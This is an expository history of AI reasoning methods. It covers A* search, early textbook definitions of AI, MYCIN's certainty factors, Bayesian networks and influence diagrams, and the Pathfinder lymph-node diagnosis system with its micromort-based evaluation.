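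The guarantee depends on h never exceeding the true remaining cost. Suppose A* were about to return the path that costs 7. A node on the lowest-cost path, in this case B, would still be open, because A* opens the next node on that path whenever it closes one. A* has already found the lowest-cost way to B, so g(B) is exact, and h(B) is no more than the true remaining cost. So f(B) can't be more than 5, the cost of the lowest-cost path. A* always takes the open node with the lowest f, so it must take B before it can accept G at 7. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved this for any network in which every link costs at least some fixed positive amount, which stops the algorithm from following ever longer paths without end.

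An estimate that is too high can break the guarantee. If h(B) were 4 instead of 1, f(B) would be 8, and A* would take G at 7 and stop. Setting every estimate to 0 preserves the guarantee but gives the search no guidance. Suppose S also had a link of cost 1 to a node C that was at least 10 from the goal. With h(C) = 10, A* would never explore beyond C, because f(C) would be 11. With h(C) = 0, it would explore C before B.

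Hart and his colleagues also proved that, under a mild assumption about the estimates, A* explores the fewest nodes needed to guarantee a shortest path. Straight-line distances satisfy this assumption.

A* optimizes without probabilities. If every action has only one possible outcome, its expected utility is the utility of that outcome, so minimizing cost maximizes utility in this special case. The estimate h is a lower limit on a cost, not an average over possible outcomes. A* also does not weigh the benefit of a better path against the extra searching needed to find it. It would examine thousands more nodes to save one mile, whereas the maximizing house seller counts the cost of every week of waiting.

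### Definitions and chapters

Textbooks usually defined AI by the tasks machines should perform or the human abilities they should reproduce. Jackson's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (1985, first published in 1974) defined it by what people would say requires intelligence. Elaine Rich's textbook, first published in 1983, compared computers with people. Maloof (2015) lists definitions from two other well-known textbooks, one by Patrick Winston and one by Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott.

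| Textbook | AI is |
|---|---|
| Jackson | the ability of machines to do what people would say requires intelligence |
| Rich | the study of how to make computers do things that people do better |
| Winston (1984) | the study of ideas that enable computers to be intelligent |
| Charniak and McDermott (1985) | the study of mental faculties by means of computational models |

None of these definitions includes a standard for choosing between actions. Under Charniak and McDermott's definition, a program that reproduced human errors could be as good a piece of AI as one that avoided them. In his 1992 edition, Winston changed his definition to the study of computations that make it possible to perceive, reason and act, which added action but no test of whether an action was good.

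The order of chapters shows what the authors considered basic. In the preface to *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1982, first published in 1980), Nilsson stressed production systems, which apply if-then rules to a store of data, and the predicate calculus, the standard logic of objects and their properties. He began with search, including heuristic methods such as A*, and continued with three chapters on logic and deduction and two on planning. No chapter or section heading mentions probability, utility or decision theory.

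Rich also put search near the front, at least in the second edition of her textbook, which she wrote with Kevin Knight. In the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Winston started with ways of representing knowledge, then covered means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver. He came to optimal search two chapters later. Students could therefore learn within a few chapters both to stop at any solution and to find the best one, as techniques for different problems.

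Some of these books covered probability. Charniak and McDermott had a chapter on uncertainty and expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' knowledge. *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Genesereth and Nilsson, 1987) went further, with a chapter on uncertain beliefs that covers Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence. But the publisher described the book as an account of AI from the standpoint of logic, and the chapter comes after six others on representing facts, drawing conclusions and learning. The chapter's headings are about how probable a sentence is, and none is about using that probability to choose an action.

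The last chapter of Genesereth and Nilsson is about agents. It starts with "tropistic" agents, which react only to what they currently perceive, and "hysteretic" agents, which also have an internal memory, then turns to "knowledge-level agents", the term that Newell's address suggests. Russell and Subramanian later cited the book for a fairly standard way of describing an agent, as a function that assigns an action to each possible sequence of perceptions. This textbook therefore presented AI systems as agents, in a framework built on logic, eight years before Russell and Norvig's.

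None of the headings in Nilsson's 1980 book or in Genesereth and Nilsson's book mentions utility. This suggests that neither book emphasized it, though either may still cover costs or odds under another heading.

### Early work with decision theory

A few researchers had used decision theory in AI long before 1990. Doyle lists I. J. Good's work on chess (1962), Anthony Gorry's on diagnosis (1968), and two 1977 works on choosing strategies, one by Robert Sproull and one by Sproull and Jerome Feldman. He adds that much other work on heuristics was implicitly about economic rationality, although researchers rarely said so or used the formal theory.

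Feldman and Sproull applied decision theory to planning. They took a standard puzzle, in which a monkey must work out how to reach some bananas, and gave the monkey a utility function. The monkey could then weigh the value of the bananas against the effort and reliability of each plan, and judge how much planning was worthwhile.

Suppose that pushing a heavy box under the bananas takes 3 units of effort and works 90% of the time, while pushing a light but unsteady box takes 1 unit and works half the time. If the bananas are worth 10, the heavy box has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and the light box has 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the bananas are worth only 4, the light box is better, by 1 to 0.6. Newell's basic principle would select neither box, because the monkey doesn't know that either plan will work.

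## Why did AI abandon probability, and how did Bayesian networks bring it back?

Many AI researchers gave up on probability in the 1970s because a full probabilistic model needed far too many numbers, and the usual way of simplifying it relied on assumptions that were often false. They turned to if-then rules with scores for uncertainty. In the 1980s, Bayesian networks brought many of them back to probability. A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, is a directed graph that represents a joint probability distribution by specifying how each variable depends on a few others. It usually needs far fewer numbers than a full model, and it lets an expert choose which independence assumptions to make.

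### Diagnosis with Bayes' rule

Most of the early probabilistic programs diagnosed diseases. They used Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a disease D after a doctor has observed evidence E:

P(D given E) = P(E given D) × P(D) / P(E).

P(D) is the prior probability of the disease, before the evidence is considered, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose that 30% of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, and that 80% of the patients with appendicitis and 20% of the others are tender on the lower right side. The probability that a tender patient has appendicitis is then 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%.

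Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds, England, built one of the most successful of these programs. According to *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (Hasman, 1999), the program used probabilities from patient records to choose among seven common causes of sudden abdominal pain, and de Dombal's group tested it on 304 new patients. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) puts its accuracy at over 90%, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians.

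The program did less well elsewhere. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a trial with 16,737 patients at eight centers. The program's most probable diagnosis was right in 68% of the 5,739 cases that doctors ran through it and that had a known final diagnosis. The doctors who supplied the data were more junior than those in the original study. Still, the accuracy of the first doctor to see each patient rose from 46% to 65% after the program arrived. The program doesn't account for the whole gain, because doctors who got only its standard form for recording symptoms improved to 57%.

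### Too many numbers

De Dombal's program needed only a modest table of probabilities because it simplified the problem. In general, a patient may have any combination of n diseases, which makes 2ⁿ possible diagnoses. If each of m findings is present or absent, they can occur in 2ᵐ combinations, and a program needs the probability of every combination under every diagnosis. The probabilities under each diagnosis add up to 1, so the last one follows from the rest. That leaves 2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1) conditional probabilities, plus 2ⁿ − 1 priors. For 10 diseases and 20 findings, there are more than a billion conditional probabilities.

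The problem becomes manageable if we assume that each patient has exactly one of the diseases and that the findings are independent of one another once the disease is known. A program can then multiply the findings' separate probabilities. For n diseases and m findings, the model needs only m × n conditional probabilities and n − 1 priors. With 10 diseases and 20 findings, that is 200 conditional probabilities and 9 priors.

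Critics called this simplified model "idiot's Bayes". It can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the tender patient also winces when the doctor presses the same spot, and wincing has the same probabilities as tenderness. The program would multiply again and raise the probability of appendicitis from 63% to 87%, although the wince adds almost no new information.

*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes how opinion turned against the model in the early 1970s. One group of researchers found that a program's accuracy fell significantly as they added findings, and they traced the decline to false independence assumptions. Hasman reports that the program built by de Dombal's group also got worse when they extended it to other conditions, such as gynecological disorders.

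AI researchers also abandoned probability for reasons that had little to do with the mathematics. Henrion and colleagues noted that many of the early programs were awkward to use and that users found their results hard to understand. Even a later desktop version of de Dombal's program took a doctor about five minutes per patient. Many AI researchers also knew little about probability, and by then they had an appealing alternative.

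### MYCIN's certainty factors

The alternative was to store knowledge as if-then rules, as Newell and Simon had done in their later models of problem solving. The best-known example in medicine was MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. In 1975, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published its method for handling uncertainty.

In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, their 1984 account of the work, MYCIN's developers recalled that the physicians who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to". The developers first tried to represent these phrases with probabilities and combine them by Bayes' rule, then gradually moved to a scale of their own.

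Each rule has a certainty factor between −1 and 1. A positive number means the evidence raises belief in the conclusion, and a negative number means the evidence lowers it. The certainty factor measures this change in belief, not the probability of the conclusion.

David Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (1992) illustrates the arithmetic with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Dr. Watson, a practical joker, telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing, and the more reliable Mrs. Gibbons reports the same. The rules are:

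- If Watson calls, the alarm is ringing (0.5).
- If Mrs. Gibbons calls, the alarm is ringing (0.9).
- If the alarm is ringing, there is a burglary (0.99).

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y − xy. The two calls therefore support the alarm with a factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. When one rule's conclusion is another rule's evidence, the program multiplies the two factors, so the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

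With this method, experts had to supply only one number per rule and no prior probabilities. Programmers also believed they could add or remove a rule without changing the others. Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked whether the method was meant to describe how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. Shortliffe and Buchanan answered that it was neither, since they mainly wanted a program that performed well. They reported that MYCIN's decisions were comparable to those of experts.

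### What a certainty factor means

Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, soon argued that MYCIN had not abandoned probability. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), he showed that a substantial part of its method was equivalent to probability theory with an assumption of independence.

Heckerman made the connection exact in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), a paper for a Los Angeles workshop on uncertainty and probability in AI. The workshop became an annual conference, which gave researchers who favored probability a regular place to meet.

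Heckerman started by pointing out a fault in the original definition of certainty factors. Shortliffe and Buchanan had defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative one as the share of the existing belief that it removes. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the positive evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the negative evidence comes first, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The order in which a doctor learns two facts shouldn't matter, and it doesn't in MYCIN's formulas for combining factors, so the definition and the formulas were inconsistent.

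Heckerman kept the formulas and looked for a definition that would fit them. He found one in the likelihood ratio, λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the hypothesis after the evidence are λ times the odds before it. The certainty factor is then

CF = 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 if λ is less than 1.

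Watson's factor of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 2, and Mrs. Gibbons's 0.9 corresponds to a λ of 10. If the calls are independent both when the alarm is ringing and when it isn't, the ratios multiply to 20. Converting back gives 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, exactly what MYCIN's formula gives. The formula for chains of rules, however, only approximates the laws of probability.

This translation revealed the method's hidden assumptions, including one about priors. A likelihood ratio of 20 turns even odds into a probability of 95%, but it turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into only 2%. Henrion and colleagues pointed out that MYCIN used certainty factors in place of the probabilities of infections when it recommended treatment, so in effect it treated all infections as equally common.

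The simplified Bayesian model, or "idiot's Bayes", requires findings to be independent given each disease. MYCIN's formula also requires them to be independent given that the patient *doesn't* have the disease, which can fail when there are three or more possibilities. Heckerman and Horvitz showed this with three urns in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*. One urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, another holds only white balls, and the third holds only black balls. Someone picks an urn at random, then draws balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next.

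Draws from any given urn are independent, so the simplified Bayesian model is exactly right. If the first ball drawn is black, the probability that the urn is mixed stays at one third, but a black ball drawn after a white one proves that the urn is mixed. The rule "if the ball is black, the urn is mixed" therefore needs a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but MYCIN's method allows only one number per rule.

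MYCIN's developers knew about many of these problems. By January 1976 Shortliffe had written a long internal memo about them, arguing that the team should consider a version of MYCIN that used prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly because they lacked time but largely because MYCIN was already performing well.

### Why uncertain rules interfere with one another

Programmers valued rules because logical rules are modular. If two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, regardless of how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. MYCIN treated uncertain rules as modular too, but they usually aren't.

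Heckerman and colleagues gave a medical example. Peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, is evidence of appendicitis, so an expert might write the rule "if peritonitis, then appendicitis" with a factor of 0.7. Suppose the patient has vaginal bleeding. This suggests a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb), which can also cause peritonitis. The bleeding makes peritonitis more likely, so the rule would raise belief in appendicitis. But appendicitis has become less likely, because the pregnancy would explain the peritonitis.

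Adding a single rule would not fix this. In the burglary story, an earthquake can also set off the alarm, so Holmes might add "if there is an earthquake, a burglary is less likely". But this rule would lower his belief in a burglary even if nobody had reported an alarm, in which case the earthquake is no evidence about burglary. To be right in every case, he would need a separate rule for each combination of calls and news reports, and the rules would multiply much as the probabilities did in the full Bayesian model.

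Rules also count the same evidence more than once. If radio, television and newspaper reports each support a claim with a certainty factor of 0.5, MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.875. It gives the same result if all three reporters relied on one telephone interview, even though the three reports together are then worth little more than one.

How much these errors mattered depended on the task. Henrion and colleagues cited a comparison by Ben Wise (1986) in which certainty factors responded to the evidence only half as strongly as they should have and, in a quarter of cases, moved belief in the wrong direction. Most methods did well when the evidence was strong and consistent, but when it was weak or conflicting, methods like MYCIN's sometimes did no better than guessing. The errors mattered less for MYCIN itself, because it could recommend treatment for a group of likely infections without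 picking the right one.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Henrion all advocated probability, but Shortliffe, one of the inventors of certainty factors, came to a similar view. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman wrote that belief networks overcame many of the older method's limitations.

### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, each node is a variable, such as whether a patient has a cold. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second may depend on the value of the first, which is called its parent. The arrows can't form a cycle. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and a node without parents has a prior. The probability of a complete scenario is the product of one entry from each table:

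P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents).

Henrion and colleagues drew a small network about sneezing. A cat can cause an allergy attack, and either an allergy attack or a cold can cause sneezing. The arrows run from cat to allergy, from allergy to sneezing, and from cold to sneezing, so

P(cat, allergy, cold, sneezing) = P(cat) × P(allergy given cat) × P(cold) × P(sneezing given allergy and cold).

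A full table for four yes-or-no variables needs 2⁴ − 1 = 15 probabilities. This network needs eight: one each for the cat and the cold, two for the allergy and four for sneezing. The difference grows quickly in larger networks if each node has few parents.

The missing arrows represent the expert's assumptions about independence. There is no arrow from the cat to sneezing because, in this model, a cat causes sneezing only through an allergy. Once we know whether the person is having an allergy attack, the cat adds no information about sneezing. "Idiot's Bayes" is a simple Bayesian network, with one node for the disease and an arrow from it to each finding. An expert who thinks two findings are related can add an arrow between them, but must then specify a few more probabilities.

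If a node has many parents, its table can still be very large. One solution is the "noisy-Or" rule, under which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. If a cold and an allergy each cause sneezing with probability 0.8, the probability that neither does is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so a person with both sneezes with probability 0.96. One network for internal medicine had about 4,000 findings, each with some 80 possible causes on average. A full table for 80 causes would need 2⁸⁰ probabilities, while the noisy-Or rule needs 80, plus one for causes outside the model.

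Experts still have to supply these probabilities when there are no data. Advocates of Bayesian networks answered that an expert can always do so, because a probability can express a person's degree of belief. But an expert's estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Hasman reports that when de Dombal's group replaced their patient data with clinicians' estimates, their program's performance dropped significantly.

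Bayesian networks let experts give probabilities in the direction they find easier. Physicians are usually more comfortable judging how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly the symptom suggests the disease. The strength of that evidence also changes whenever the disease, or a rival explanation, becomes more or less common. MYCIN needed rules that ran from symptom to disease. In a Bayesian network, the arrows can run from cause to effect, and the program can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the disease given the symptom.

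Bayesian networks had several independent origins. Heckerman traces them to Sewall Wright in 1921, I. J. Good in 1961 and W. F. Rousseau in 1968. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, did much to make them practical for AI in the 1980s.

### How a cat explains a sneeze

Suppose a cold and a nearby cat each have a probability of 0.1. An allergy attack has a probability of 0.5 with a cat nearby and 0.05 without one. Sneezing has a probability of 0.8 with either a cold or an allergy attack alone, 0.96 with both, and 0 with neither.

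Before anyone looks for a cat, the probability of an allergy attack is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. With a cat in the room, it is 0.5. The table gives the probability of each way the person could come to sneeze.

| | No information about a cat | Cat in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Cold only, and sneezing | 0.1 × 0.905 × 0.8 = 0.0724 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.040 |
| Allergy only, and sneezing | 0.9 × 0.095 × 0.8 = 0.0684 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.360 |
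| Both, and sneezing | 0.1 × 0.095 × 0.96 = 0.0091 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.048 |
| Sneezing, total | 0.1499 | 0.448 |
| Probability of a cold, given sneezing | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Probability of an allergy, given sneezing | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Sneezing raises the probability of a cold from 0.1 to 0.54. Seeing a cat then lowers it to 0.20, because an allergy has become a likely explanation for the sneezing. Researchers call this pattern "explaining away", and MYCIN's rules got it wrong in the cases of appendicitis and the burglar alarm. If it isn't known whether the person is sneezing, seeing a cat correctly leaves the probability of a cold at 0.1, and neither case needs a special rule.

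### Pearl's message passing

The table lists every scenario in which the person sneezes. But a network of n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ scenarios, so this method becomes impractical beyond about a dozen variables. Between 1982 and 1988 Pearl developed a faster method, in which a program does a small calculation at each node and passes the results along the arrows. He and Jin Kim published a version in 1983 for singly connected networks, which have at most one path between any two nodes.

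A message that follows an arrow carries the probabilities of the parent's values, given the evidence on the parent's side. A message that goes against an arrow carries the probability of the evidence on the child's side for each value of the parent. With a cat in the room and a person sneezing, the program finds the probability of a cold as follows:

1. The message from "cat" to "allergy" is that there is a cat, so the probability of an allergy attack is 0.5.
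2. "Allergy" passes this 0.5 to "sneezing".
3. "Sneezing" sends two numbers to "cold". If the person has a cold, the probability of sneezing is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.88. If not, it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
4. At "cold", the program multiplies these numbers by the priors, which gives 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.088 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The probability of a cold is 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.36), or 0.20.

The two numbers in step 3 give a likelihood ratio of 0.88 / 0.4 = 2.2. Without information about the cat, the same step gives a ratio of about 10.7. In MYCIN's terms, the rule "if sneezing, then cold" would need a certainty factor of 0.91 before anyone saw the cat and 0.55 afterwards. Message passing computes the right strength each time, while an expert writing rules for MYCIN had to fix it in advance.

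In a singly connected network, the time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But most real networks have more than one path between some nodes. For example, if winter makes colds more common and allergies less common, there are two paths from the season to sneezing. The messages from "cold" and "allergy" are no longer independent, and multiplying them gives wrong answers. One of Pearl's solutions was to assume it is winter and pass the messages, do the same for the other seasons, and average the results, weighted by each season's probability. Each extra variable that needs this treatment multiplies the work.

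No method is likely to be fast on every network. Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on all of them would also provide fast methods for a large class of problems. That class includes a version of the traveling-salesman problem, for which nobody has found a fast method.

Many useful networks were still manageable. Henrion and colleagues reported that a program called HUGIN took less than five seconds to diagnose nerve and muscle disorders with a network of about 1,000 nodes. The internal medicine network, with about 4,500 nodes and many loops, appeared to be too hard for exact methods, so researchers developed approximate methods for networks like it. Some draw random scenarios and estimate the probability of each disease from how often it occurs, with more draws giving better estimates. Others use heuristic search to find the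 few combinations of diseases that account for most of the probability, and one such program found the most probable combinations in the internal medicine network within seconds. Programs with limited computing power therefore still needed heuristic search to find the probabilities.

### From beliefs to choices

A Bayesian network gives probabilities, but deciding what to do also requires utilities. Suppose the person who is sneezing can take a pill that cures an allergy attack but causes drowsiness. An untreated attack lowers utility by 10, and drowsiness lowers it by 6. Before anyone sees a cat, the expected loss from going without the pill is 0.52 × 10 = 5.2, which is less than 6, so the person should not take it. With a cat in the room, the expected loss rises to 9.1, and the person should take the pill. Someone with the same beliefs who minds drowsiness less, losing only 2, should take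 it in both cases.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson had already developed a way to include such considerations. They worked in decision analysis, the practice of applying decision theory to real choices in business, government and medicine. In 1981 they described the influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and utility. Circles usually stand for uncertain variables, rectangles for decisions and a diamond for utility. An arrow into a decision shows what the person will know when making it. A program can compute the expected utility of each option and recommend the option with the highest.

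In one diagram in Henrion and colleagues' article, a patient with heart disease has to decide whether to have an angiogram, a test that shows the state of the arteries, and whether to have bypass surgery. An arrow from the test result to the surgery decision means the patient will know the result before deciding on surgery. The utility depends on years of life, quality of life and cost, and patients may weigh these differently.

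MYCIN also needed to weigh harms and benefits, but it didn't represent them separately. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that most of MYCIN's certainty factors mixed probability with utility. One rule suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that could have caused the infection. The experts had given *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. This may have led to sensible treatment, but nobody could tell from the certainty factor how likely a *Pseudomonas* infection was.

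Henrion and a colleague compared the two approaches by building two systems for diagnosing and treating diseased apple trees. The rule-based system recommended a fungicide whenever it found enough evidence of a fungus. The influence diagram took more work to build, but it also included the price of the treatment and the value of a healthy tree. In one case it showed that the fungicide was barely worth using, which surprised the expert who had supplied the knowledge. He changed his mind after going through the analysis. His change of mind doesn't prove that the diagram was right, since he had also supplied its numbers and nobody reported what happened to the tree.

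In another study, Jayant Kalagnanam and Henrion asked expert mechanics how likely each part of a faulty motorcycle engine was to have failed and how long it would take to test. The fastest way to find the fault, on average, is to test parts in order of the ratio of testing time to probability of failure, starting with the lowest. For instance, a two-minute test of a part with a 20% chance of being at fault should come before a ten-minute test of a part with a 50% chance. In a simulation based on the mechanics' own estimates, this rule took about 20% less time on average than the order the mechanics said they would use. The advantage persisted even when the estimates contained substantial errors.

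## What did the Pathfinder medical system show about decision theory in practice?

Pathfinder, an expert system for lymph node diseases, showed that a program based on probability could cover a large field of medicine with reasonable effort, but it gave much weaker support for choosing diagnoses by expected utility. Its designers started with if-then rules in 1983 and had a Bayesian network by 1991, a change of methods that also took place across AI.

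### A program for pathologists

Pathologists diagnose diseases by examining tissue, usually under a microscope, and lymph nodes are among the hardest tissues to diagnose. Heckerman and colleagues cited a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, in which experts had to change as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases. Some mistakes are fatal because they delay treatment. In *Update on the Pathfinder Project*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1989) put the chance of curing Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, at 90% with prompt treatment. If a pathologist mistakes it for a harmless infection, the chance may fall below 20% by the time the patient returns with serious symptoms.

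A pathologist enters a few features of the tissue into Pathfinder. The program lists the possible diseases with their probabilities and suggests what to look for next. The pathologist then enters what they find, and the process repeats. In one demonstration, four features narrowed more than 60 diseases to one, the early phase of AIDS.

### From rules to Bayes' rule

The first version used purely logical rules and could not represent uncertainty. It also asked its questions in a fixed order, so many were irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration. This frustrated Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied the medical knowledge.

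The designers then considered fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with vague terms such as "rare". They rejected it when they found that experts used the terms differently. One expert called a certain type of cell rare if a tissue section contained one to five of them, while another used the word for one to ten. Instead, the designers asked four experts to agree on exact definitions.

The next version used a simplified form of Dempster–Shafer theory, which measures how strongly each piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Each observation gives a disease some support s between 0 and 1, and the program computes

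belief = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Two observations with a support of 0.5 therefore produce a belief of 0.75. This formula is weak because no observation can lower a belief. If the pathologist then sees something that never occurs in that disease, the support is 0 and the belief stays at 0.75, while Bayes' rule would reduce the probability to 0.

Nathwani had given the team two numbers for each disease and feature: how strongly the feature suggests the disease, and how often the disease produces the feature. He kept insisting that the second number was more reliable. The team realized that it was the probability they needed for simple Bayes, a model that critics called "idiot's Bayes". They switched Pathfinder to simple Bayes without telling him. After running several cases, he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

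Nathwani couldn't have been reacting to the name of the method, since he didn't know anything had changed. But he had tried only a few cases, so the team needed a formal test.

### Measuring mistakes in micromorts

Some wrong diagnoses do far more harm than others, so a formal test needs a way to compare mistakes. The Pathfinder team used the micromort, a unit from the decision analyst Ronald Howard equal to a one-in-a-million chance of death.

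Nathwani judged how bad each diagnostic mistake would be by imagining himself as the patient. For a serious mistake, such as having Hodgkin's disease and being told it was mononucleosis, he imagined a pill that would either cure him or kill him at once and painlessly. He rated the mistake by the highest risk of death at which he would still take the pill. For a minor mistake, he said how much he would pay to avoid it and converted that amount into micromorts, or one-in-a-million risks of death, at $20 each. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, he rated them at 5 micromorts. This conversion works only for small risks. A person who would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,000 would not agree to certain death for $10 million.

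The score for a program's diagnosis is the expected utility that the patient loses by getting it instead of the best diagnosis. Suppose that missing Hodgkin's disease costs 300,000 micromorts, treating a mononucleosis patient for Hodgkin's costs 20,000, and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. The expert, whose probabilities are the standard, thinks that Hodgkin's has a probability of 10% and mononucleosis 90%. The expected losses are:

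- 0.1 × 300,000 = 30,000 micromorts for a diagnosis of mononucleosis
- 0.9 × 20,000 = 18,000 micromorts for a diagnosis of Hodgkin's

Hodgkin's is the better diagnosis, even though mononucleosis is nine times as likely. A program that put the probability of Hodgkin's at only 5% would choose mononucleosis, which would raise the patient's expected loss by 30,000 − 18,000 = 12,000 micromorts. If it put the probability at 8%, it would still choose Hodgkin's, so the error in its estimate would not affect the patient.

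### Three methods on the same cases

*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), first presented in 1988, uses this measure to compare simple Bayes, the Dempster–Shafer method and a method that multiplies likelihood ratios. The third is closely related to MYCIN's certainty factors. All three methods used the same probabilities from Nathwani, and each chose the disease with the highest score. Nathwani also rated how well each method's output matched his own beliefs.

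| Method | Diagnoses that matched the standard, out of 24 | Average loss in micromorts | Nathwani's average rating, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Likelihood ratios | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The Dempster–Shafer method did far worse, with an average loss equal to about a 1% risk of death. This result is evidence against the team's simplified version more than against the theory, and Heckerman presented it as a warning of what can happen when novices design such a method.

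The evidence against certainty factors is weaker. Simple Bayes got the higher rating, but patients would have been equally well off under either method, and Nathwani preferred the likelihood-ratio method in five cases. Both methods double-count related features, which makes simple Bayes too confident. The likelihood-ratio method makes an additional independence assumption that tends to even out the scores, partly correcting this error. It also had an advantage in the test that MYCIN lacked, because the program calculated the ratios from Nathwani's probabilities instead of asking him to estimate them.

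Heckerman started with 26 cases but dropped two. In both, Nathwani found the list of features confusing, and simple Bayes and the likelihood ratios gave every disease a score of 0. Leaving these cases out favors the two methods that failed on them.

Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, reported that early versions of Pathfinder got more than 10% of cases wrong because Nathwani had assigned a probability of 0 to findings that were unlikely but possible. Under Bayes' rule, one such finding rules out a disease regardless of the other evidence. Nathwani went through the whole table of probabilities again, paying close attention to unlikely events.

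### Building the network

Simple Bayes still ignored the relations among features. In some diseases, for example, a lymph node with abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) is much more likely to have damaged sinuses, the channels that carry fluid through it. A Bayesian network can represent this, but Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and 100 features, too many for Nathwani and Heckerman to draw the network directly.

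Heckerman invented two tools to make this possible. With the first, the similarity network, Nathwani linked diseases that pathologists tend to confuse. For each linked pair, he drew a small network of the features that help tell the two apart, and a program merged the small networks into a large one.

The second tool, the partition, reduced the number of probabilities Nathwani had to estimate. The amount of dead tissue in a node, for instance, depends on how aggressive the disease is, so Nathwani could group equally aggressive diseases and give one set of probabilities for each group. When he had estimated each disease separately, he had given slightly different probabilities for diseases that should have had the same ones. He could rarely repeat an estimate to more than one significant figure.

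The finished network needed 74,854 probabilities. The program derived 61,118 of them from the partitions, so Nathwani had to supply only 13,736, fewer than the 16,620 he had supplied for simple Bayes. Construction took about 85 hours, compared with 48 for the simple Bayes version, not counting testing and refinement.

### The evaluation

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the two versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A less specialized pathologist examined the slides and entered the features. Nathwani saw only her list of features and gave his own disease probabilities, which served as the standard. He then rated the two versions' outputs without knowing which was which.

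| | Simple Bayes | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that matched the standard, out of 53 | 47 | 50 |
| Nathwani's average rating, 0–10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Average loss in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The ratings showed that the network was better, but not whether the improvement justified the extra work. Measuring the improvement in micromorts made it possible to compare the two in dollars. At $20 each, the 324 micromorts saved per case are worth about $6,000. If the builders earned a combined $400 an hour, the savings from three cases would cover the cost of the additional hours.

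The dollar figure is very uncertain, though. In the 1988 paper, Nathwani had valued a micromort at $10, which would halve the figure. The losses also came from very few cases, because a diagnosis that matched the standard lost nothing. All of the simple version's loss came from six cases, and the standard deviation of 1,684 micromorts implies that nearly half of it or more came from just one. The difference in losses had a significance level of 0.08, so randomly shuffling the losses between the two versions would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Researchers usually require 5% or less. The evidence for a difference in ratings was much stronger, with a significance level of 0.007.

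Only part of the improvement came from the network's structure. Heckerman and Nathwani examined the 12 cases in which the network's rating was more than 1.5 points higher than the simple version's. Representing the relations among features had helped in eight of them. In two, the improvement came from Nathwani knowing more than he had when he supplied the earlier probabilities. However, the simple version had been tested and corrected more, which should have favored it.

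### One expert in three roles

Nathwani supplied the probabilities, the utilities and the standard for judging the diagnoses. The evaluation therefore measured how well Pathfinder reproduced his judgment, and it would not have penalized the program for repeating his mistakes.

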